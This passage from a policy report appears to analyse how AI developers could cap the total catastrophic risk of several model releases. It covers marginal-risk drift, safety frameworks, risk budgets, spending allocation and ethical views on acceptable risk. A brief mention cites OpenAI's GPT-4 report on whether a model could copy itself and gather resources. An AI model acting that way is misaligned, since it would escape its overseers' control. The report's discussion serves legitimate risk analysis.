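Every improvement passes the 0.5% test, and later ones would keep passing it indefinitely. The middle column is accurate but doesn't show the total. A 4% limit on the last column would stop the fourth version. The developer can prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at the start of the period and never adding its own releases to it.

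Two companies can cause the same drift together. If they take turns releasing models, and each release may add a 0.5% risk to that of what the other has made available, the total added risk after ten releases is 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that none of its releases added more than half a percentage point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

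Adding up the marginal risks can understate the total. Suppose C and a rival's open model would help the same criminals in the same way, with a 3% risk of catastrophe if at least one of the models is available. Once both companies have decided to publish, neither can reduce the danger by withdrawing alone, so both can claim a marginal risk of zero. The total risk is still 3%, and the two companies could remove it by agreeing not to publish. A developer should therefore also consider how much it could reduce the risk by acting together with its competitors.

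The baseline may also depend on what the developer does. If a release adds 0.5% and has a 60% chance of prompting a rival to make another release that adds 0.5%, the decision adds about 0.8%. If a rival has a 70% chance of publishing weights like C's regardless, C's marginal risk is about 0.9%, before counting any extra danger from publishing sooner. It is zero only if the rival is certain to publish. The company making this forecast also stands to profit from a high estimate of the rival's chance of publishing.

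An argument from marginal risk is therefore most convincing when the baseline consists of things that have already happened and nobody can undo, and least convincing when the baseline is a prediction about competitors who are making the same prediction about the developer.

### What developers' frameworks limit

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. Ziosi and colleagues explain that these frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response. Under some frameworks, crossing a threshold stops a release or further development. Others, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks, require stronger safeguards as a model crosses each threshold.

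Capability thresholds can't be added up to measure total risk. Two models that fall just short of a dangerous level of hacking ability might together create a large risk, or barely more risk than one of them alone. To apply a total limit, the developer has to estimate the probability that each model will cause harm, given its abilities, safeguards and users.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that frameworks usually judge the different risks of one system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, one at a time, and that criteria for combining them are "often absent or left implicit". A company that hasn't decided how to combine the risks of one system is poorly prepared for the further step of combining the risks of several releases.

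One reason they give is that harms as different as financial losses, deaths and privacy violations are hard to put on one scale. Nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable, either. These are good reasons not to combine every kind of harm into a single score, but they are less of an obstacle to limiting the total risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, because the developer can express the risk from each cause as a probability of the same kind of outcome.

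The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to set criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should cover uncertainties including improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around its safeguards. The code also allows developers to estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Words may be less misleading than made-up numbers, but a developer can't add two "moderate" risks and compare the sum with 4%.

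A safety margin could change the decision about C. If the true total could be twice the developer's estimate, the estimate has to be no more than 2% to stay within the 4% limit. Releasing A and then B brings the estimate to 1.69% with A's full effect, but adding C raises it to 3.66%, which is too high. Ziosi and colleagues say that companies often leave out safety margins.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. The scores cover what companies had written by 2025, so they don't show how the companies behave or whether later versions of the frameworks are better.

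A company may have a legal reason to keep its risk limit vague. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A written limit of 4% would make violations easier to recognise, so a company's lawyers have a reason to avoid a number even though the public has a reason to want one.

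### Reactors and rocket flights

Other industries also have to choose between limiting each unit and limiting the total. The figures in this comparison are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What the regulator limits | Limit | Activity | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 reactors for one year | 1.0% |
| Each reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 reactors for 40 years | 33% |
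| Each rocket flight | 1 in 10,000 | 10 flights in a year | 0.1% |
| Each rocket flight | 1 in 10,000 | 200 flights in a year | 2.0% |

The annual risk from rockets rises twentyfold even though every flight meets the same limit. Similarly, a developer that starts releasing models every month instead of every year increases its annual risk, even if each release meets the same limit.

Separate risk limits for each unit make more sense for reactors and rockets than for AI releases that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. After an accident at one reactor, the regulator can make later accidents less likely by inspecting or closing the others, but nobody can tighten the limit after an irrecoverable catastrophe.

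Nuclear engineers also have better ways to estimate whether a plant meets its limit. They use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees to follow a failure forward to its possible results. Ziosi and colleagues say comparable methods for AI are at an early stage. They also point out that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds, so two companies can use the same word for very different risks.

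### Writing a risk budget

A risk budget divides the total limit into shares. With a 4% limit, the developer might write this one.

| Item | Share |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5% |
| B, after defenders use A to make repairs | 1.2% |
| C, after the same repairs and B's withdrawal | 2.0% |
| Internal use, and links nobody has noticed | 0.3% |

The shares add up to 4%, so the total can't exceed 4% however the risks are correlated, provided that no item exceeds its share. The last share is small enough that three months of waiting would use it up, at the rate of 0.1% a month assumed earlier for a model that only safety staff and testers can use. The interaction between B and C would need a share of 1%, so under this budget the developer must withdraw B first.

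Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more elaborate budget for a single AI system. They define risk as the harm the system should be expected to cause over a period, then divide it among the system's data, hardware and models. A monitoring program predicts the system's behaviour, estimates which component caused any difference from its prediction, and changes how the system uses that component. They prove that this can keep risk within the budget under certain assumptions.

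Adjusting the shares as evidence arrives would suit a developer, but three details need changing. Banerjee and Raju include any interactions in the components' shares. For releases, it is better to list interactions separately, because the one between B and C disappears if B closes. Their measure also gives the same value to a 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm and a certain loss of 10 units, so a developer that wants to cap the chance of catastrophe needs a separate budget for it. Finally, months of normal behaviour shouldn't increase B's share much, because they are weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

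Product teams will want large shares of the risk budget and low estimates of their products' risk. A developer could ask each team for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for safety cases that argue the chance of catastrophe is below a threshold during a stated period. A risk budget needs arguments in this form, but they say methods for writing safety cases for frontier AI are still new. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should judge these arguments. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and found that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

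When the releases don't all fit within the limit, the developer needs a way to choose among them. Huemer's own answer to the threshold paradox is to drop absolute rules and weigh each reason by its probability. For a developer, this amounts to requiring a set amount of benefit for each percentage point of risk. Suppose it requires 8 units. With the benefits used earlier, A provides 5 units against a required 4, and B provides 30 against a required 16, so both pass. C provides 20 against a required 24, so it fails. Splitting B into three launches wouldn't change the result, because the benefit and the requirement would shrink together.

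Putting a price on risk doesn't by itself limit the total risk. Ten independent releases like B would each pass the price test, but their combined risk would be 18.3%. The developer can use the price to choose between releases and a limit on total risk to decide when to stop releasing.

### Dividing the safety effort

If the planned releases exceed the limit, the developer can also spend money on making them safer. Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget among independent risks. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk before any spending, a the amount that each million dollars adds to that chance, and v the number of millions spent. The aim is to maximise the chance of surviving all of the risks:

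(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Under the best plan, the developer ranks the risks by s/a and spends first on the one with the lowest ratio. A risk has a low ratio when people are unlikely to survive it, or when each million spent reduces it a lot. Each million spent on a risk raises its ratio by exactly one. Once the lowest ratio matches the second lowest, the developer divides spending equally between those two risks until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out.

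For example, suppose three dangers have survival chances of 20%, 30% and 60%. A budget of $100 million could raise any one of these chances by 30 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to percentage points gained per $1 million are about 67, 100 and 200. The first $33 million goes to the first danger, raising its ratio to 100. The first two dangers then share the remaining $67 million equally, and the third gets nothing. The chance of surviving all three rises from 3.6% to 9.6%. Dividing the money equally among all three would raise it only to 8.4%.

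Elga and colleagues found the tendency to spread money too evenly, described earlier, in the first of two experiments, which together had 2,072 participants. They used a measure of evenness that reaches its maximum, about 1.10, when the split is perfectly equal. People's choices averaged 1.03, while the best choices averaged 0.83.

The second experiment presented the same problems in different ways. One group of 797 people saw them in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 also saw how many times larger that chance would become if they spent the whole budget on that disaster, which gave them the information they needed to rank the risks. Neither version improved people's choices. The extra figure may have been confusing, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions. But even those who passed made much the same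 mistakes.

Starting survival chances hardly matter when the risks are small, as the earlier comparison of B and C showed. A reader on the EA Forum raised this as an objection for risks of 10% or less, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

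Spreading money too evenly can still be a serious mistake when the risks are small. Suppose the developer has $10 million, and each million spent lowers A's risk by 0.02 percentage points, B's by 0.1 or C's by 0.08.

| How the developer spends $10 million | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No spending | 5.42% |
| One third on each release | 4.77% |
| Everything on B | 4.45% |

The even split achieves only about two-thirds of the possible reduction, because much of the money goes to A, where it does little good. So the reader's objection removes most of the reason to favour the most dangerous release, but there is still reason to concentrate spending where it works best. Neither plan meets a 4% limit. Meeting it by spending on B alone would take about $14.7 million, if every million reduced risk as much as the first.

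It probably wouldn't. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes steady returns, which is unrealistic because the cheapest repairs usually come first. With falling returns, the developer should move to C once spending another million on B would remove less than about 0.08 points. Comparing results this way could produce a fairly even division without the developer assuming that equal shares are fair.

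The formula also assumes that each dollar helps only one release, but a better test for the skill that B and C might both have learned from their training data could lower both risks. If each million spent on the test removed 0.06 points from B and 0.06 from C, the total would be about 0.12, more than the same money could remove from B alone. A developer that gives each product team its own safety budget could easily miss this, because to either team the shared test would look worse than working on its own release.

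## How much risk a developer may impose on others

The 4% limit in the last example was arbitrary. A developer can calculate how to stay within a limit, but choosing one requires an ethical argument, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no part in the decision.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He thinks a company releasing a powerful model has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because the company doesn't know the probability of disaster, far more is at stake, and the company doesn't ask the people it puts at risk. The second reason is debatable, because the possible benefits, such as a cure for cancer, are also worth far more than five minutes.

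### Growth against survival

The expected-value view holds that a developer may impose a risk when the likely benefits outweigh it. It assumes we can measure gains and losses on one scale, and that benefits to some people can make up for dangers to others. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this view to AI as a whole, using a model in which AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

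How much risk a developer may impose on others depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and describe it with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling somebody's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it. When γ is 3, people approach the ceiling faster.

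In the first version of the model, society chooses how long to run the AI, at an extinction risk of 1% a year. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should stop when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't run the AI at all, because the multiple is already above the new threshold of 5.

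In the second version, society takes the whole risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both give people more years.

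Giving later generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations would live longer too.

Jones's formula can also show how much A, B and C would have to achieve. The calculation below is this report's own and takes γ as 2. Starting from Jones's figures of 2% annual growth and a life expectancy of 100 years, a large enough permanent rise in either one would justify the risk.

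| Releases | Risk | Growth needed | Or life expectancy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 2.3% a year | 101 years |
| A and B | 2.49% | 4.0% a year | 105 years |
| A, B and C | 5.42% | 13.6% a year | 112 years |

Adding C more than triples the growth rate needed, because people who are already rich gain little from more growth. If γ is 3, no amount of growth would justify releasing all three. Even A would have to raise growth permanently by more than a quarter of a percentage point, which would be a lot for one cyber-defence tool. A better argument for releasing A is that it makes the other releases safer.

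The best objection is that the acceptable risk in Jones's table ranges from 1.9% to 95.1%, so a company could choose the assumptions that permit what it already wants to do. Honest calculations can also be wrong. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which extends the model, Houlden reported in August 2025 that an error had affected his results on pausing. The corrected code favoured a pause in some cases where the original had not.

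The reply is that every decision to release a model relies on some view of these matters, and a calculation opens that view to criticism. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to let the developer choose γ. Jones says he does not aim to give an exact answer. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people think extinction is worse.

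### Longer lives against survival

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom centres his argument on longer lives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is dangerous too, and so is delaying superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have made.

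In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that worked as intended might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, increases expected lifespan if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the highest worthwhile risk falls to 33%.

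Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch rather than whether to. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, his basic formula gives a best delay of 3.2 years, by which time the risk is 9.8%. At the same rate of progress, the formula gives a delay of zero whenever the risk starts below 9.8%.

In his more detailed versions, the best policy is often to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for some months or a few years. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the system itself, and its length should depend on what their tests find. In his model of testing, a system whose risk is 10% when tested passes nine times out of ten, while one whose risk is 80% passes one time in five. Researchers test again each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Such tests would usually catch a terrible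 system but could easily miss a very dangerous one.

These high limits apply to A, B and C only if the three releases bring comparable benefits. For someone with 40 years left, a 5.42% risk of death shortens expected life by about 2.2 years. To make up for this, the releases would have to add about 2.3 years to an average life, slightly more than the loss, because only people who survive get the extra years.

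The main objection is that the paper counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that even very long delays can be worthwhile if we count future generations and the delays make extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Bostrom replied to critics online that he would not endorse this narrow perspective all things considered, but that it might form part of a more complex view. His reply is a fair defence of the research, but it means a developer can't cite the 97% figure as Bostrom's view of acceptable risk.

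The simplest model also leaves out who gains and who loses. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would be justified under this model, because average lifespan would rise from 40 to 56 years.

### A fixed limit

Another approach is to set a maximum probability of catastrophe and refuse to exceed it, whatever the benefits. Russell proposes an annual limit of this kind for AI, and safety regulators set numerical limits in other industries. The main premise is that the benefits a company produces don't entitle it to expose other people to unlimited danger. A fixed limit also prevents the company from justifying more risk by raising its forecast of the benefits.

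Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar distinction in international standards. General risk management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm. Under both, an organisation decides during planning, before it analyses the risks, which ones are acceptable. Otherwise, a developer that had already estimated C's risk at 3% would be tempted to set its limit at 3%.

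According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson would accept that risk because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström won't name a number, but says his would be far lower than current risk levels, which he believes are above 10%.

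Aaronson's 2% limit covers continued AI development as a whole, so it can't serve as an allowance for each release. B alone would use all of it. Even much smaller limits look large when we multiply them by the number of people at risk.

| Limit on the chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Reduction A would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 million | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 50-fold |
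| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 5,000-fold |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | 40-million-fold |

The best objection is that nobody can justify one number over another. A developer could compare its risk with the dangers people already face. Bostrom puts the annual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. For someone in that group, A's 0.5% risk would equal six to ten years of ordinary danger. But this comparison leaves out the loss of society itself, which survives when young people die in accidents but would not survive extinction.

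The developer could instead start from how long humanity should survive. A 99% chance of surviving the next thousand years would require a total extinction risk of no more than about one in 100,000 a year. Somebody still has to choose the 99% and the thousand years, then decide how much of that risk one company may impose.

Defenders of a fixed limit can reply that it may be reasonable without being uniquely correct. A town needs a speed limit even though nobody can prove that 30 is better than 29. This argument is persuasive when the proposed limits are close together, but reasonable people might propose limits for AI that differ by a factor of a million. The strongest argument for a fixed limit is therefore that people other than the developer can set it in advance and hold the developer to it.

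They also need a way to check it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that researchers' estimates of the risk from advanced AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). No test of B could convince people who disagree this much that its risk was one in a million. Häggström argues that the developer must show convincingly that the risk is small before it releases the model. Under that rule, doubt about whether B meets the limit counts against releasing it.

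### Precaution about ruin

The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue that repeated small chances of ruin, which roughly means an irrecoverable catastrophe, are unacceptable. If large benefits justify a 1% chance of ruin today, the same argument could be used to justify another tomorrow. After 69 independent risks of this size, ruin is more likely than not.

The argument holds only if the developer keeps taking risks that don't get much smaller. If its first release carried a 1% risk, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and the risk kept halving, the total would never exceed 2%, however many releases it made. The developer would have to show that each release was half as dangerous as the one before, even as its models became more capable.

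Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and concluded that this was very unlikely, but as Häggström recounts, they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test without knowing, as we do now, that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. Häggström finds a similar statement in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that fully understanding these risks would take more research.

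The main objection is that inaction carries risk too. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year from other causes, or 9.5% over a century, and a new technology would halve the yearly chance but carry a one-time 2% risk of ruin when first used. Using it would lower the century's total risk to 6.8%. If the existing danger were only 0.01% a year, using the technology would raise the total from 1.0% to 2.5%. Using the technology and forgoing it are equally risky when the existing danger is about 0.04% a year, but nobody can measure a risk that small.

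Taleb's side can reply that this objection covers only technologies that reduce the chance of ruin, not ones that make people richer or more comfortable. It also doesn't cover Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day, because humanity survives them. On this view, the developer should reject B and C unless they prevent a larger catastrophe. A might be acceptable if rivals are going to release dangerous models anyway and defenders make the repairs in time. If B and C are the only threats that A would reduce, the developer can prevent more danger by cancelling B and C than by releasing A.

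Taken literally, a ban on any chance of ruin would also stop people from crossing the street. Häggström notes that a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war, so even a short walk has some tiny chance of leading to a global disaster. The rule therefore needs a threshold below which a chance doesn't count, and whoever sets that threshold must again justify a number. The rule still has an advantage over an ordinary fixed limit, because it makes developers consider how many times they will take the same risk.

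### Rights and consent

On a rights-based view, the developer may not endanger people without their consent, even if the average person would benefit. Unlike the taxi passengers, who can refuse the jump, the eight billion people who would share the risk from B have no choice.

The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that forbidding all risk to others would forbid ordinary life. Anyone who drives a car or lights a gas stove slightly endangers the neighbours. A risk threshold would permit these activities, but it brings back the problem of the two skiers, in which acts that each fall below the threshold exceed it in combination.

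One answer is that people can accept everyday risks as part of a fair exchange. A driver endangers other people but benefits from the roads and from everyone else's freedom to drive. This argument could justify imposing recoverable risks from AI, provided the people who bear them share in the benefits and are compensated if they are harmed. It is much weaker for C, because many people would gain little from open weights and can't impose a similar risk in return, and nobody could compensate them after an extinction.

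Requiring each person's consent would also in effect ban every risky project on this scale, because one person can't refuse B's extinction risk without refusing it for everyone. In medicine, a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's. Häggström discusses this problem and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that medicine's rule doesn't suit decisions like these, but that companies still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole.

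In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström proposes that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent altogether, and says that calculating what would be good for people does not establish what they want. Overriding their wishes for their own good would be paternalism, which he rejects when it brings a high chance that everyone dies.

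One objection is that a majority can't consent for the minority. If 60% of people voted for C, more than three billion would still face a risk they had rejected. But because the risk is shared, blocking C would also impose the minority's choice on the majority. We might reasonably require more than a bare majority when the losing side could lose everything, and a vote would still be fairer than letting the company decide alone.

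### Judging risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists judge an act by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Some assess people's objections by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while others consider the complaints of the people who end up harmed.

Suppose a pill would prevent mild headaches for eight billion people but give each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Everyone might reasonably accept that risk beforehand. But about 8,000 people would die, and each would have a much stronger objection to the pill than anyone would have to being denied it and getting a headache. The same dispute arises if B would help most people a little but expose a few thousand, whom nobody could identify in advance, to ruinous fraud.

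The two sides disagree less about extinction, because either everybody dies or nobody does, so no small group is harmed for everyone else's gain. Someone who judges by the outcome has to decide whether to discount the victims' complaints by the chance that there will be any victims. If they don't, they must reject every release with any chance of extinction, which is Nozick's problem again. If they do, each person's complaint about B becomes a 2% chance of death, which is the same complaint the other side considers.

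People can still gain or lose by different amounts. Suppose A, B and C together would lead to medical advances that add three years to everyone's life, at the usual risk of 5.42%.

| Years left without the releases | Expected years left with them | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 | +2.3 |
| 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |
| 70 | 69.0 | −1.0 |

The average person gains from the releases, so maximising expected value would favour them, but anyone with more than about 52 years left to live loses. A contractualist would first consider the person with the strongest objection, who is probably a healthy child with little to gain and many years to lose. Bostrom agrees that people's interests conflict, but argues that an earlier launch would generally benefit people who are old, sick or poor, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours moving faster. A contractualist could accept that a dying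 patient also has a strong objection to delay, but would then have to compare it with the child's objection to the releases, and contractualism has no simple formula for doing this.

### Who may set the limit

One view is that an accountable public institution should set the limit on risk, because people may never agree on what it should be. A company that would profit from a release shouldn't decide how much danger other people must accept, just as a judge shouldn't hear a case about their own property. Amodei's proposed law would move part of the decision out of the company by letting a government block a release or internal deployment.

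The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, which is some evidence against the objection that governments are too slow. The bigger weakness was that outsiders didn't know how US officials chose GPT-5.6's first customers, and the Fable order gave no details of the concern behind it. A public body can hardly consent on people's behalf if those people can't see what it approved or why.

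Companies may also capture the regulator, gaining so much influence over it that it serves their interests. An agency will often depend on a developer's staff to explain the developer's models. Independent testers and published reasons would reduce this danger but wouldn't remove it. Even so, a partly captured agency may still be better than letting the company approve its own release, because the agency may sometimes refuse.

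Governments can also create new risks. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. An international ban might lead some countries to cheat, require powerful enforcement, or become permanent when people meant it to be short. He thinks a rule allowing release once a system meets certain safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, although officials would struggle to write precise criteria. These are stronger arguments against a worldwide ban than against a public body that reviews A, B and C one at a time.

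The hardest problem is that a national government would be approving a global risk. Fewer than one person in twenty lives in the United States, so the US government's approval can't amount to the world's consent. This matters most for C, because people in every country can copy the weights. B is easier, since each government can try to block the service in its own territory. The developer could reasonably treat its own government's approval of C as necessary but not sufficient, and ask other governments and an international panel to review it too. Their approval would still leave out people whose governments don't represent them.

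For democratic consent, Häggström also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. No agency can meet this condition by itself, and in August 2025 he said that neither part of it was in place.

### What experts and the public accept

Recent surveys say more about how likely people think a catastrophe is than about how much risk they would accept.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more if development continues as usual. They put the chance above 5% for all 24 even with pragmatic safety measures. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so society could recover from many of these harms. The experts also judged AI users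 and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, and developers and public authorities to be among those most responsible for dealing with the risks. This supports the worry about consent, because the people most exposed don't make the decisions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares estimates from 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 with those of people attending an event at Harvard. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Before the event, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. They had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public.

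Researchers who keep working on AI do not necessarily find a 5% risk acceptable. They may believe that their own work makes AI safer, or that somebody else would take their place. Even if they did accept the risk for themselves, they couldn't accept it on behalf of their neighbours.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also finds that the experts who know least about AI safety tend to be the least worried. This could mean that learning about the risks makes people more concerned, or that people who are already concerned are more likely to study them.

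People's general attitude to risk also affects their support for AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. A vote on C would therefore depend partly on how many voters are willing to take risks, and cautious voters would bear the same danger as everyone else.

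None of these figures measures the limit people would choose. A more useful survey would state the probability, describe the benefits, and ask whether the respondent would accept both. It would also ask about the total risk, since someone might accept 2% for B and 3% for C without realising that they had agreed to almost 5%. Häggström's guess, which a survey could test, is that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

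### Order, spacing and time to object

The five positions differ on whether the developer's schedule matters once we know the total risk.

| Position | Order | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Matters if it changes the risks or the benefits people enjoy along the way | Matters if waiting changes either one |
| Fixed limit | Matters only if it changes the total | Matters if the limit is annual |
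| Precaution about ruin | Matters only if it changes the total | Matters only if the developer can learn something and stop |
| Rights and consent | Favours B before C, because people can still withdraw their consent to B | Matters, because people need time to refuse |
| Public authorisation | Favours B before C, because the authority can still close B | Matters, because the authority needs time to review each release |

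An annual limit can give the developer a bad reason to space out its releases. Suppose the limit is 3% a year. Making all three releases in one year would break it, but the developer could release A and B this year for 2.49%, and C next year for 3%. Each year would be within the limit, but the total risk would still be 5.42%, and the developer would not have given anybody a choice.

A pause can have moral value even if it leaves the risk unchanged. Suppose the developer announces in January that it will publish C in April, and explains the 3% risk. Nobody objects, and the developer publishes C as planned. The probability of catastrophe is the same as if it had published C in January without warning, but people had a chance to refuse. Similarly, a taxi driver who asks his passengers before speeding up treats them better than one who doesn't ask, even if they would have said yes.

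This value disappears if an objection can't change anything. When a developer gives three months' notice of a fixed publication date, people only learn what will happen to them. Z.ai's delay before releasing GLM-5.3 had this weakness because the company set its length at the start. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since most people at risk from C will never hear about it.

Waiting often does less harm than it seems, because only the deaths that the release would have prevented count against a pause. About 5.1 million people die in 30 days. If B would prevent one in a thousand of those deaths, a 30-day pause would lead to 5,100 deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would more than offset this in expected lives. The same delay would be very hard to defend for a medicine that would save many more lives and carried no chance of extinction.

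A developer that wants its pause to be more than a delay should publish the estimated risk of the release and the total risk so far, in terms the public can understand. It should also name a body outside the company that can extend the pause or stop the release. That body should be able to withdraw permission for B later, but it has to decide on C before the weights are public.
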